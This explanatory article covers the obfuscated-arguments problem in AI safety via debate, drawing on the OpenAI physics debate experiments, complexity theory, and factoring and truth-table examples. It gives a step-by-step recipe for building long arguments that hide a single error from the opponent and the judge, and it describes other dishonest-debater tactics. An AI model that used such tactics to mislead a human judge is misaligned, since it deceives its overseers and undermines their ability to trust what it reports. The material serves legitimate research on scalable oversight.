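# Obfuscated arguments: flawed arguments whose error neither side can find

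## How debate between two AI systems is meant to favour the true answer

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a human judge who is less capable than either decides who wins. In experiments on debate in 2020, researchers encountered obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false conclusion. Each contains an error that nobody can find with reasonable effort, including the debater who made the argument, even when both debaters know the conclusion is false. Almost any single step that someone checks is correct.

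Debate is a proposal for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot grade. Developers commonly train language models by having a person compare answers and training the model to give the kind that person preferred. This works as long as the person can tell a good answer from a bad one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sort tasks by how much the human can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. Other tasks, such as a robot's backflip, are too hard to demonstrate but easy to recognise when done well. For a third kind of task, a person can look at an answer and an explanation of it and still not know whether the answer is right.

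A task can be too long for people to check in full. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of drafting a law or a contract. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so someone would have to check every passage, but no developer can pay experts to read an entire contract for each training example.

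One could train a second system to point out flaws in the first one's answers. But the human may be unable to tell whether an alleged flaw is real, and then needs someone to criticise the criticism, and so on. Irving and colleagues carry this series of criticisms through to its end and make it a game.

### One path down the argument tree

Both systems see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the human reads the exchange and names the winner. The debate is zero-sum. The systems train by playing against copies of themselves, much as AlphaZero learned Go. A novice who cannot judge AlphaZero's opening move can still watch another copy try to exploit it and count the score at the end. After training, the system can give its answer without a debate.

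Beth Barnes, who ran experiments at OpenAI with people as the debaters, said in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan that a debate is mainly a source of training signal and that one transcript proves fairly little. A win is evidence for the winner's answer only if the loser played well and raised the criticisms that mattered.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from software. One system, the coder, writes a large change to a program and claims that it is correct. The other, the reviewer, looks for bugs. The debate might go like this:

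1. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns the wrong value on a particular input.
2. The coder traces the function through that input and argues that the value is right.
3. The reviewer picks one step of the trace, a call to a library function, and claims that the library does not behave as the coder assumed.
4. The coder cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the production system runs a version of the library that differs from the documentation.

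The judge now looks up which version runs in production, a quick check that doesn't require understanding the rest of the change.

The five moves follow one path through a much larger argument tree. The claim that the whole change is correct is at the top. It splits into subclaims (this function is right, that function is right), which split into smaller ones (this step of the trace is right), until the tree ends in leaves that the judge can check directly. In recursive debate, one side splits the current claim, the other picks the subclaim it wants to attack, and they repeat this on that subclaim. With two subclaims per claim and twenty levels of splitting, the tree has 1,048,576 leaves, of which the judge checks one.

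The judge can decide the debate from one leaf without checking the other million. If the top claim is false, and the judge can see at each split that the subclaims together would establish the claim above them, then at least one subclaim is false. The honest debater picks a false subclaim at each split, so after twenty choices the debate reaches a false leaf, which the judge recognises. If the top claim is true and its defender splits it only into true subclaims, every leaf is true, whichever path the opponent chooses. This is also why the rules punish a change of subject. In a debate over holiday destinations that Irving and colleagues sketch, a debater who has argued for Alaska and answers the case for Bali with "Hawaii" loses immediately.

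If the judge finds that the leaf is false, the argument fails, whoever the debaters were and however well they played, because the argument is conjunctive, meaning that it fails if any one of its steps fails. A true leaf is only one of a million, so it supports the conclusion only if the opponent would have led the judge to a false leaf had the tree contained one. If the tree has a single false leaf and the opponent guesses at every fork, it reaches that leaf in about one in a million debates. Barnes told Filan that the "magic" of the method lies in using the debaters' knowledge of where the mistake is. A judge who chose the path would only be guessing, and so would a debater without that knowledge.

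### Five classes of problem

The 2018 paper also has a theorem about how much a weak judge can decide this way, and the theorem needs some vocabulary from complexity theory, the part of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory they demand. The main contrast is between polynomial and exponential growth. Take a question that is n symbols long. An algorithm that needs n³ steps handles n = 100 in a million steps; an algorithm that needs 2ⁿ steps would take about 10³⁰. Theorists treat polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible". Five classes of yes-or-no question matter for debate:

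- P: a computer can answer the question in polynomial time.
- NP: whenever the answer is yes, there is a reasonably short written proof of it, which a computer can check in polynomial time. Finding the proof may be far harder than checking it.
- MA: as NP, except that the checker may flip coins and occasionally err. If the answer is yes, some proof convinces the checker more than two times in three; if it is no, every purported proof convinces it less than one time in three. Repeating the check shrinks both errors. The letters stand for Merlin, who supplies the proof, and Arthur, who checks it.
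- PSPACE: a computer can answer the question with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. Perfect play in Go with a cap on the number of turns belongs here.
- NEXP: as NP, but the proof may be exponentially long and the checker may take exponential time.

Each class contains all those listed before it.

To connect these complexity classes to oversight, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time. H alone can solve problems in P. If one AI system proposes a proof and H checks it, together they can solve problems in NP. This corresponds to ordinary training on human approval, where the system can do things the judge cannot, as long as the judge can recognise success. Adding an opponent who gets one reply extends this one step above NP, each further round adds another step, and a debate with polynomially many rounds reaches PSPACE.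 Their theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play in a debate of polynomially many steps gives the right answer.

The proof is short. By a textbook result, every PSPACE question q can take the form

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

or in words: is there a first statement such that, whatever the opponent replies, there is a next statement such that, whatever the opponent replies, and so on until H accepts? Let one debater, Alice, choose the statements marked ∃ ("there exists") and let Bob choose those marked ∀ ("for all"). If the answer to q is yes, Alice has a winning reply to everything Bob can do. If it is no, Bob has one to everything Alice can do. When both play optimally, whoever wins has the right answer, and the judge has done nothing except run H once on the finished transcript.

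Cross-examination, a later addition to the rules, lets a debater question a saved copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy does not know what happened afterwards, so it cannot adapt its answers to fit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit Barnes and Paul Christiano with showing that cross-examination extends the class of problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP.

### What the debaters have to compute

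Optimal play is a strong assumption. The proof guarantees that a winning reply exists but leaves open how much computation it takes to find. Irving and colleagues explicitly allow the debaters unlimited computing power, and one of their own examples shows how much the result depends on this. Alice states how many primes lie below a very large number x and, to support this, how many lie in the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is wrong and the two parts add up to it, at least one part is wrong too. Bob picks a half, Alice splits it in the same way, and they continue until a single number remains and the judge tests whether it is prime. For a range of 2ⁿ numbers this takes about n rounds, and the judge never does anything harder than addition and one primality test.

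To win, Bob has to know which half Alice miscounted, so he has to be able to count primes himself. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. For n = 200, Bob would need about 10³⁰ steps to win a debate that lasts 200 rounds. He could do this with unlimited computation, but a real Bob would have to guess which half to attack, and Alice's false total would have a good chance of surviving.

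Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They took from it the hope that the judge's weakness need not limit the answers. Barnes later called the assumption "totally unreasonable" in the interview with Filan, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe it as too strong in their 2026 paper. The protocols in the 2023 and 2026 papers both drop it.

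The theorem also assumes that the judge, H, is limited but never makes a mistake. People do make mistakes, and Irving and colleagues discuss this concern at some length. A judge may hold on to a false belief whatever the debaters say. A dispute over a thousand-page proof may come down to an inference about "forgetful functors", which the judge would have to check by its logical form without knowing what the words mean. Obfuscated arguments would remain a problem even if nobody ever misjudged a leaf, because the problem arises earlier, in the choice of which leaf the judge sees.

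### Completeness, soundness and the truth advantage

A debate protocol is trustworthy if it has both completeness, meaning that a debater with a correct claim can win, and soundness, meaning that a debater with a false claim can be made to lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define both numerically. If Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no", completeness c means that when the answer is yes, an honest Alice convinces the judge with probability at least c, whatever Bob does. Soundness s means that when the answer is no, an honest Bob keeps the probability that the judge accepts "yes" at or below s, whatever Alice does. The definition requires c to be above one half and s to be below it. If the judge and debaters are deterministic, c is 1 and s is 0.

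Debate is meant to get the judge to accept true claims and reject false ones. Either is trivial to guarantee alone, because the judge could simply accept everything or reject everything. Obfuscated arguments make it hard to guarantee both. If the judge trusts a long argument whenever the opponent fails to produce a flaw, the judge will accept some false claims. If the judge instead distrusts it whenever the opponent insists that there must be a flaw somewhere, a dishonest opponent can have any long, correct argument rejected by saying the same about it.

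Debate is supposed to have a truth advantage, meaning that it moves judges towards true conclusions more readily than towards false ones. Irving and colleagues argue that the method's usefulness depends on whether "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an empirical matter in any given setting. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda from the same year, presents the central assumption of debate as the claim that telling the truth is easier than lying, and raises the question of whether this extends beyond statements that are easy to fact-check. The two claims differ slightly, because a lie could be harder to construct than the truth and still be too hard for the opponent to refute, and a debate's outcome depends on the difficulty of refutation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a stricter definition than either, in which the honest debater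 must do well with a fixed amount of computation even against an opponent with unlimited computation.

The 2018 paper has one experiment that bears on the claim, using images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time; when the debaters chose the six, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Much of the gain came from requiring the liar to name its false digit in advance. Without that rule, any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, and the honest side won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four, still above the judge's accuracy with random pixels.

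That is a real advantage for truth, but the setting favoured it. No debater could lie about a pixel, and the honest debater could see the whole image, so it never had to search for evidence against a lie. The result is weak evidence of how well debate works on questions where finding that evidence is the main difficulty.

Irving and colleagues recognised that a debater much stronger than its opponent might tell lies the opponent cannot refute. They proposed matching the two in strength, which is easy when both are copies of one model. Matching them does not help if hiding an error is easier than finding it. Both debaters can then know that a conclusion is false, while the one attacking it still cannot point to a false claim that the judge can check. In the 2020 physics debates, where people argued both sides, the side defending the wrong answer was able to build arguments of this kind.

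## The physics debates of 2020, in which the problem was found

Researchers at OpenAI tested debate using only people. Debaters who had thought hard about physics stood in for the two AI systems, and judges who knew little physics stood in for the human overseer. If a layperson can't get honest answers from two competing physicists, developers have little reason to expect them from two AI systems that know more than the developers do.

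The work began in 2019 with loose rules. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates in which two people took turns writing up to 350 characters, and workers hired online then read the transcript, but hurried. The team switched to better judges who could question the debaters, but the debates still failed, even when smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The researchers then set a target: judges should name the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. They also stopped collecting statistics on a fixed set of rules and instead ran debates mostly among themselves, looking for ways the dishonest side could win, changing the rules to prevent them, and starting again.

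Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. A good question had to fool attentive judges but not the debaters, have one clear answer, and take more than a single insight to settle. The team gave up on a question about slinkies because the debaters couldn't find a convincing explanation for what a slinky does, even though videos showed it.

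*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) reported on the rounds that followed. Judges recruited through Positly, an online service for finding study participants, had given poor verdicts, partly because they were inattentive or reasoned badly. The researchers therefore wrote a screening test and accepted people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. Such judges could follow an argument but were unlikely to work out the answer alone. Because some puzzles were ambiguous, the researchers also added a "question-definer", who knew no more physics than the judges and ruled on what a question meant without seeing the debate.

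That August, in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, the team had advertised for outsiders to argue the dishonest side and offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters. Barnes planned to start with a few adversaries, then bring in more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins if the first few found no flaw in the debate rules.

### Cheap tactics and the rules against them

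The first problem was that dishonest debaters could evade questions. In one free-text debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater pretended not to know what "varying" meant and asked a new question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. The researchers therefore made both sides state a set of claims, object to each other's claims, and continue on a single pair of claim and objection. The judge decides the debate on the last and narrowest pair. In their demonstration, one debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and the other objects that there are eight. They then dispute whether there are five or four up to 10, and finally whether there are two or one between 5 and 10, which the judge can check.

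In this format, a debater could still suggest a false answer using only true claims, which left the opponent no false claim to attack. The researchers therefore added a question to every round about which answer was better given everything in that round. The honest debater could take the debate to that question and argue that the claims, though true, didn't support the conclusion. The researchers also had judges compare two answers to a question instead of deciding whether a claim was true, because some claims, such as "the king of France is bald", have no clear truth value.

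It took more work to stop debaters from shifting the meaning of a term. In another iceberg debate, the ice held a large pocket of air. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so water spills out of the tub. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and the air together, whose displacement stays the same, or only the remaining ice, whose displacement does increase. The debater used the second meaning when the opponent disputed the increase and the first when the opponent disputed the spill. A judge who looked at only one half of the argument would not see the switch, and the honest debater had little room to explain it, because the rules allowed 250 characters for a claim and everything that supported it.

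Barnes told Filan that she had first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need. This was hopeless, because an opponent can always ask about something that isn't on the list. Christiano mentioned the difficulty to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, and she suggested asking a version of the debater that lacks the later knowledge. The result was cross-examination. The honest debater asks the saved copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air, and the copy can't tell which meaning would be convenient:

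- If it answers "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the step from greater displacement to spilt water.
- If it answers "ice and air", the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, since the air escapes and does not sink.
- If it answers differently when asked several times, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the researchers devised two rules as substitutes. Under the first, a debater who gets an unexpected answer may restart the debate from the point where the disputed term first appeared. Under the second, a teammate of the opponent answers the question, having seen the debate only up to the original statement. This gives debaters a reason to leave clear notes about what they mean.

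A dishonest debater could also loop by returning to the same question whenever chance let it pick the next branch, so that the debate never reached anything the judge could check. Barnes worried about forced draws as much as dishonest wins, because a method that usually ends in draws is useless. Under the rule meant to prevent looping, both sides state at the end of each round whether they will give up a little of their score to choose where the debate goes next. If neither will, the debate ends, and if both will, one is chosen at random. An honest debater who knows where the error is can give up points several times, reach the error, and recover the points by winning, whereas a dishonest debater attacking a sound argument gives up points without finding an error.

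Discouraging overstated certainty required a change in scoring. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true, and the honest debater reports 98% while the opponent reports 99.99%. If the judge favours whoever gave the true outcome the higher probability, the opponent wins 98 times in 100, and training on wins teaches debaters to exaggerate. Barnes and Christiano switched to a proper scoring rule, which gives a debater the best expected score for stating its real probability. In one such rule, the score is the logarithm of the probability a debater gave to the true outcome. Compared with the honest debater, the exaggerator then gains about 0.02 whenever the claim is true and loses about 5.3 whenever it is false. Over 100 such claims, the exaggerator gains about 2 in total and loses more than 10.

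They also had to deal with answers that depend on each other. A dishonest debater may offer claims A and B, which together would refute the right answer. The honest debater is sure that at least one is false but doesn't know which. Giving each a probability of 50% would imply a 25% chance that both are true if the claims were independent. The rules therefore make later answers conditional on earlier ones. The honest debater gives A 50%, then gives B 0% on the assumption that A is true, so the probability that both are true is zero. This lets a debater report that an argument contains an error without saying where it is, but the judge still decides the debate on one small claim.

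### An error that nobody can point to

The payment rule rewards an honest debater who knows where the error is. One who knows only that an error exists will keep paying and finding nothing, just like the dishonest debater the rule is meant to punish. Cross-examination doesn't help either if the opponent has a definite argument in mind, answers every question consistently, and doesn't know where the error is.

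Barnes had already met this difficulty in 2019, while playing both sides of a debate about two pipes that squirt water. She believed that without friction the water from both pipes had to travel equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But Barnes and colleagues give the following argument for the dishonest side:

1. At constant height, the pressure in a fluid is lower where the fluid flows faster. This is Bernoulli's principle.
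2. The principle applies when no energy is lost.
3. Higher pressure makes water squirt further.
4. The principle suggests that the pressure is higher in one of the pipes.
5. So water from that pipe squirts further.

As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure that this was wrong but couldn't find the flaw. The perpetual-motion argument might have persuaded a judge, but the team didn't want judges to weigh two whole arguments against each other, because that seemed less likely to work in subjects the judges don't understand. The flawed argument has only five steps. Barnes didn't understand the principle well enough to find the error, but a better physicist might have found it at once.

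Longer arguments make the problem worse, and a debater can exploit this deliberately. *Writeup* has a second counting example, like its demonstration with the primes up to 20, except that the debaters can count exactly only in small ranges and have to estimate in larger ones. Suppose both know the true total for a large range, and the dishonest debater claims eight more. It estimates the count for each half of the range, then raises or lowers both estimates by the same amount until they add up to the false total. Each half is now about four too high on average. If that is well within the margin of error of the opponent's estimates, the opponent has to guess which half to attack, and the same happens at the next split. If the range contains 1,024 small ranges and about eight of them end up with a wrong count, ten random choices lead to one of them in fewer than one debate in a hundred.

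By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had built argument trees of this kind for questions about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. In one tree, the dishonest debater's answer is "It speeds up", which it supports by answering "yes" to two subquestions. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, so either one of the two answers is wrong or they don't imply the conclusion. The dishonest debater supports each "yes" with further subquestions and answers, and supports those in turn. At the early forks it is unclear which half of the tree contains the mistake, and Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find it without looking at every node. A reader pointed out in the comments that, in the tree about the ball, the honest debater had spread its doubt equally over all the components. Someone who knew only that the conclusion was false would have done the same.

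They also describe how to construct such an argument:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, true or not.
2. Choose a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure it is substantial enough that, if it is false and you may assume it anyway, it helps you defend your answer.
4. Make sure it sounds like something an honest debater would claim.
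5. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
6. Repeat this many times.

The error is hard to find because the subclaim has a 50% chance of being true. If the answer is wrong, the error lies in the argument for the subclaim when the subclaim is false, and in the step from the subclaim to the answer when it is true. An opponent who knew which was more likely would know which part to attack, but at 50%, knowing that the answer is wrong doesn't help it choose. If every split is this even, an opponent who needs ten correct choices has about one chance in a thousand of making them all. The procedure is easy for the dishonest debater, who needs only subclaims that it is unsure about itself. If the debaters are two copies of one model, the opponent is probably unsure about them too. After many repetitions, the dishonest debater is either defending something true or has collected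 many false claims that it may assume, from which a false answer follows easily. Barnes and Christiano also apply the recipe in formal logic, where they can prove that exactly one leaf is false.

### Two arguments that look the same to the judge

A judge could reject such arguments on sight if honest arguments looked different. To check this, Barnes and Christiano drew parts of two honest trees. One had around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded. The other, about three icebergs, had more than 20 nodes and had reached a leaf in only one branch. In the iceberg tree, the honest debater would probably have lost if the debate had ended at node 9, because whoever wrote the tree hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations would be available. To repair the argument, the debater would have had to go back and discuss all the forces on the iceberg: gravity, buoyancy in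 water and buoyancy in air. So even an argument for a true conclusion can fail at a single node when written out for a layperson.

In the tree with around 30 nodes, the two debaters hardly disagreed about any single leaf. The largest gap between their probabilities was roughly 100% against 96%. A judge deciding which figure is nearer the truth must be more than 98% confident in the leaf to side with the honest debater, and the threshold is higher where the gap is smaller. Barnes and Christiano put it at 99% or more in many cases and thought this was probably unreasonable to ask of a judge. Yet these small gaps greatly affect how likely the conclusion is. If an argument needs 30 independent steps, the probability that all of them hold is about 29% when each is 96% likely to be right, and 74% when each is 99% likely. A layperson who can't distinguish 96% from 99% on a question about buoyancy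 therefore can't judge whether to believe the whole argument.

A dishonest debater can attack a sound argument without finding anything wrong with it. The debater says that each step is probably fine, but that with so many steps at least one must be false, though it can't say which. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument can truthfully say the same. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says a flaw is unlikely enough to trust it, and another who says a flaw is likely enough to reject it. Checking a single step rarely helps the judge tell the two cases apart, because every step of the sound argument is correct and so is almost every step of the obfuscated one. If one step in a thousand is false, the judge would have to check 900 to have a 90% chance of finding it.

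The judge could put the burden of proof on the sceptic and reject any complaint that doesn't name a faulty step. This is fair only if the sceptic could find a faulty step when there is one, and the defender of a sound argument has to convince the judge of that. Barnes and Christiano list three ways the defender can fail. The sceptic may be unable to find a faulty step because the argument is too long for anyone to search. The sceptic may be able to find one without the defender knowing this. Or the defender may know it but be unable to convey its reason to the judge, as when the reason is an intuition formed by seeing many examples.

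They looked for other telltale signs and found none that they trusted. An obfuscated argument differs from the reasoning that led its author to a belief, but an honest argument often does too, because an expert may reach an answer by shortcuts and instinct and then have to build a different, longer argument for a judge who doesn't share them. Obfuscated arguments are also long and conjunctive, but the honest trees are long and fairly conjunctive as well.

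From this they concluded that debate can establish much less than they had thought. If debaters can't be relied on to find flaws, a judge can trust an argument only when a random search would find them. The argument must either be small enough for such a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only if it has many flaws. In complexity theory terms, if the debaters can do only polynomial-time computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, where the whole proof is short enough to write down, rather than conclusions in PSPACE or NEXP, as in the earlier results. Barnes and Christiano expected this limit to matter in practice, because experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something even when they could not, in any reasonable time, write out an argument that a layperson could verify step by step.

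### How much the trees prove

Researchers already worried that optimal play can be too hard for real debaters. Barnes and Christiano claim one new observation, that in debates between people in ordinary language, a dishonest debater can frequently create this situation in a way that is hard to distinguish from honest play. Their evidence for "frequently" is weak. As far as they could tell, they could construct such an argument for every physics question they had been studying, but they give only a handful of examples and don't measure how often the tactic wins. They also show the tactic in free-form debates, where its value is less clear because a dishonest debater can already be vague, change the subject or misread the opponent.

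A few months later, Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that people can do this. They had come up with some obfuscated arguments, "eyeballed them", and judged that someone could become good at producing them with practice. She didn't think this evidence should necessarily convince others, though she was pessimistic herself.

All the published trees concern physics, and the reader who commented on the ball problem wondered whether the effect was peculiar to that subject. The reader also asked whether the researchers had shown the transcripts to other experts to see if they could find the flaws. Barnes answered that they had not done so systematically and would be excited to see someone try. Without such a test, the errors may have been hard to find only for the people who took part. Even if other experts found every error, that wouldn't settle the matter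 for AI systems, which Barnes suggested might be capable of the strategy even if people aren't naturally good at it.

The reader also proposed that when a set of arguments looks built to hide an error, the honest debater could start a debate about that, and the judge could decide whether the argument's structure is suspicious. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but she worried that an expert may be right to be suspicious and still have no grounds that a layperson could check. She gave the example of a physicist who has done many problems and feels that one approach will be messier than another.

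Barnes gave Filan a more specific example. One debater says that a problem is easier to get right by tracking energy than by adding up forces, because that was true of past problems. The opponent says that in its experience forces have worked better. To settle this by recursive debate, the first debater would have to claim that energy did better in both the first and second halves of all the problems it has seen, and the opponent would challenge one of the halves. Neither debater can do this, because an efficient learner keeps a habit without keeping a record of the examples that formed it. A judge who doesn't know physics can't supply the missing experience. Barnes said that an argument about mechanics might seem fishy to her because it used forces where energy would be simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have "no idea what reasonable argument strategies are".

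## Two worked examples: a composite number and a tree of implications

The errors in the physics trees may have been hard to find only for the few people who looked. Barnes and Christiano give two mathematical examples in which the difficulty can be stated more exactly. In one, finding the false step amounts to factoring a number too large for any known method. In the other, one can prove with a truth table that exactly one step is false, however long the argument is.

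### A number with factors that nobody can name

A composite number is a whole number with factors other than 1 and itself. A computer can show that a large number is composite without finding a factor. If p is an odd prime, dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is composite, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. Some composite numbers pass this simple test, but a refinement called the Miller–Rabin test can be repeated to detect any composite number with a probability as close to 1 as desired. For a 617-digit number, each repetition takes a few thousand multiplications. Finding the factors is far harder. No known algorithm for ordinary computers does it in polynomial time, and the security of the RSA cryptosystem depends on this difficulty.

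Barnes and Christiano take RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, and let two debaters argue about whether it has any factors. The honest debater runs a primality test, reports that the number is composite, and supports this with two claims: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is always right when it calls a number composite. The dishonest debater picks a number X and also makes two claims:

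1. There is no prime factor smaller than X.
2. There is no prime factor larger than X.

The dishonest debater picks X so that, as far as either debater can tell, a factor is equally likely to lie on either side. The honest debater knows that one of the claims is false but not which. A composite number always has a factor no larger than its square root, so the debaters need to consider only about 2¹⁰²⁴ candidates. If the honest debater could reliably identify the false claim at this split and every later one, 1,024 halvings would leave a single candidate, which would be a factor. A debater who can always answer the dishonest argument can therefore factor RSA-2048.

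Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the same strategy with q intervals instead of two. The dishonest debater claims that none of them contains a factor, waits for its opponent to pick one, and divides that interval into q smaller ones. Neither debater knows where the factor is, and each round takes the dishonest one only a few lines. The dishonest debater can also make the same complaint about the honest proof, saying that one of its two steps must be wrong but that it can't tell which.

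### Why the number is too easy

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble in a real debate. The honest proof is short enough for the judge to check in full. The honest debater can also explain that factoring is hard, which gives the judge a reason to treat the two complaints differently. If capable people search a short proof and find no mistake, there probably is none, but their failure to find a factor of a 617-digit number is almost no evidence that none exists, because they would have failed even if one did. A judge who understands this can reject any argument that relies on nobody having found a factor.

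The opponent may even be able to expose the bluff. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 follow-up to the paper on doubly-efficient debate, observes that the dishonest debater is claiming knowledge it doesn't have, since it can't tell whether an interval contains a factor. So the opponent secretly picks two large primes, multiplies them, and asks about the product to a copy of the dishonest debater that hasn't seen the debate. If the copy denies that the interval containing one of the primes has a factor, the opponent disproves this by revealing the prime.

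This works only if the opponent can make problems whose answers it alone knows, and if the copy can't tell them from the problems that come up in real debates. The post gives a case where the opponent can't make such problems. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a string that looks random. Suppose the problem is to find a string that, hashed together with a given number, yields one fixed value. Nobody can make a problem of this kind and know its answer without doing the hard search. If each problem instead specifies its own value, the opponent can easily make one by choosing a string, computing the hash, and asking for a string that yields it.

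A reader objected that the copy could answer "I don't know". The reply was that this answer would count against the copy only if one could show that the planted problems are about as hard as the real ones, which the researchers didn't know how to formalise.

In a realistic case, the argument doesn't depend on a famous hard problem, so the judge has no such warning that a flaw could be hard to find. Barnes and Christiano have in mind a model whose concepts quickly give it the answer but don't help it find the flaw in an argument that is structured differently. In the debate about the two water pipes, Barnes could infer the answer from the impossibility of perpetual motion, as one can from a primality test for RSA-2048, but she couldn't infer which step of the argument from Bernoulli's principle was wrong. A judge who knows no physics can't tell whether Barnes failed to find a wrong step because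 it was hard to find or because there wasn't one.

Nobody has shown how many real questions outside cryptography are like this. A comment under the 2024 post suggests that mild cases are common. A debater asked for the best plan or design gives the best one it has found so far, and may know that more work would turn up a better one. An opponent with more computing time can win in such cases, and one can detect the problem by giving each side extra time in turn and seeing whether the verdict changes. Factoring is different because a little more time doesn't take the opponent from having nothing to having the factor.

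### A tree with exactly one false leaf

The second construction works for any false claim F. It needs a supply of propositions that neither debater can settle and that both consider 50% likely. For example, the propositions could be about coins in sealed envelopes, where A is the claim that the first coin shows heads. "A ⇒ F" means "if A, then F", and in logic it is false only when A is true and F is false.

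The dishonest debater supports F with the claims A and A ⇒ F. Together they imply F, so at least one must be false. If the coin shows heads, A is true and A ⇒ F is false. If it shows tails, A is false and A ⇒ F is true. The debater then brings in two more coins, B and C. It defends A with the claims B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A, and it defends A ⇒ F with the claims C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F). When A is true, B makes no difference to any of these claims, and when A is false, C makes none, so four rows cover all eight combinations:

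| Coins | B ⇒ A | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true, C true | true | true | **false** | true |
| A true, C false | true | true | true | **false** |
| A false, B true | **false** | true | true | true |
| A false, B false | true | **false** | true | true |

Each row contains exactly one false claim, and each claim is the false one in a quarter of cases.

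The version in the table uses a new coin D to split any statement X into D ⇒ X and (D ⇒ X) ⇒ X. If X is true, both parts are true. If X is false, exactly one part is false, and which one depends on D. The debater can therefore keep splitting and there will still be a single false leaf. Defending A with B and B ⇒ A may seem simpler, but if A were true and B false, the debater would have put a false claim underneath a true one, and the tree would contain two errors instead of one.

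After ten levels, the debater has used 1,023 coins and the tree has 1,024 leaves. A judge who checks 20 leaves at random finds the false one about 2% of the time.

The formal version would fool nobody as it stands. At every split after the first, one of the two new claims contains the old claim twice, so the longest of the 1,024 leaves has 1,535 letters. The coins in envelopes also obviously have nothing to do with F. The recipe for ordinary language avoids both faults by using short, relevant subclaims, but then nobody can prove that only one leaf is false. The formal version still proves that an argument for a false conclusion can have as large a share of true steps as its author wants.

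### What random search costs

If each claim splits into q subclaims and the debate lasts d rounds, a random path has a 1 in qᵈ chance of reaching a single false leaf. With ten subclaims and six rounds, that is one in a million. Even an opponent with partial knowledge often misses the false leaf. In a tree with ten two-way splits, an opponent who picks the right branch 60% of the time at each split reaches the false leaf in 0.6% of debates, and one who picks it 90% of the time does so in 35%.

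Training involves many debates, so developers could try to make up for rare detection with a very large penalty. This would require judges who almost never err. Suppose a judge mistakes one true leaf in a hundred for a false one. Honest debaters are then penalized in 1% of debates, and dishonest debaters with a tree of 1,024 leaves are penalized in about 1.1%.

The 2024 post calculates how many steps recursion was supposed to save. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps that people can't check, and each of these breaks down into 1,000 steps that they can. The complete checkable argument has a million steps. In a recursive debate, one side writes out the 1,000 large steps, the opponent picks one, and the first side writes out the 1,000 small steps inside it, for a total of 2,000. If neither side can tell which large step is false, the opponent has to pick all of them, and the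 debate again takes a million steps.

Random search works for arguments that are short, or that fail only when many of their steps are false. Suppose a conclusion drawn from 1,024 leaves is wrong only if at least a fifth of them are false. If the conclusion is wrong, 20 random checks will hit a false leaf about 99% of the time. An average over a thousand measurements can be robust in this way, but a chain of a thousand deductions is not. Prover-estimator debate later made this robustness a formal condition.

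### From PSPACE to MA

The PSPACE theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computation, which Barnes and Christiano did not expect real debaters to have. They hoped that debaters would still represent enormous arguments compactly and unpack only the disputed part for the judge. Obfuscated arguments undermine this hope because the debaters may not know which part to dispute.

If both debaters are limited to polynomial-time computation, they can still write out any argument of polynomial length and have someone check every step, which is enough for problems in MA. Neither debater can read all of a longer argument, and the opponent's choice of path may be no better than a guess. Barnes and Christiano therefore put the limit at MA.

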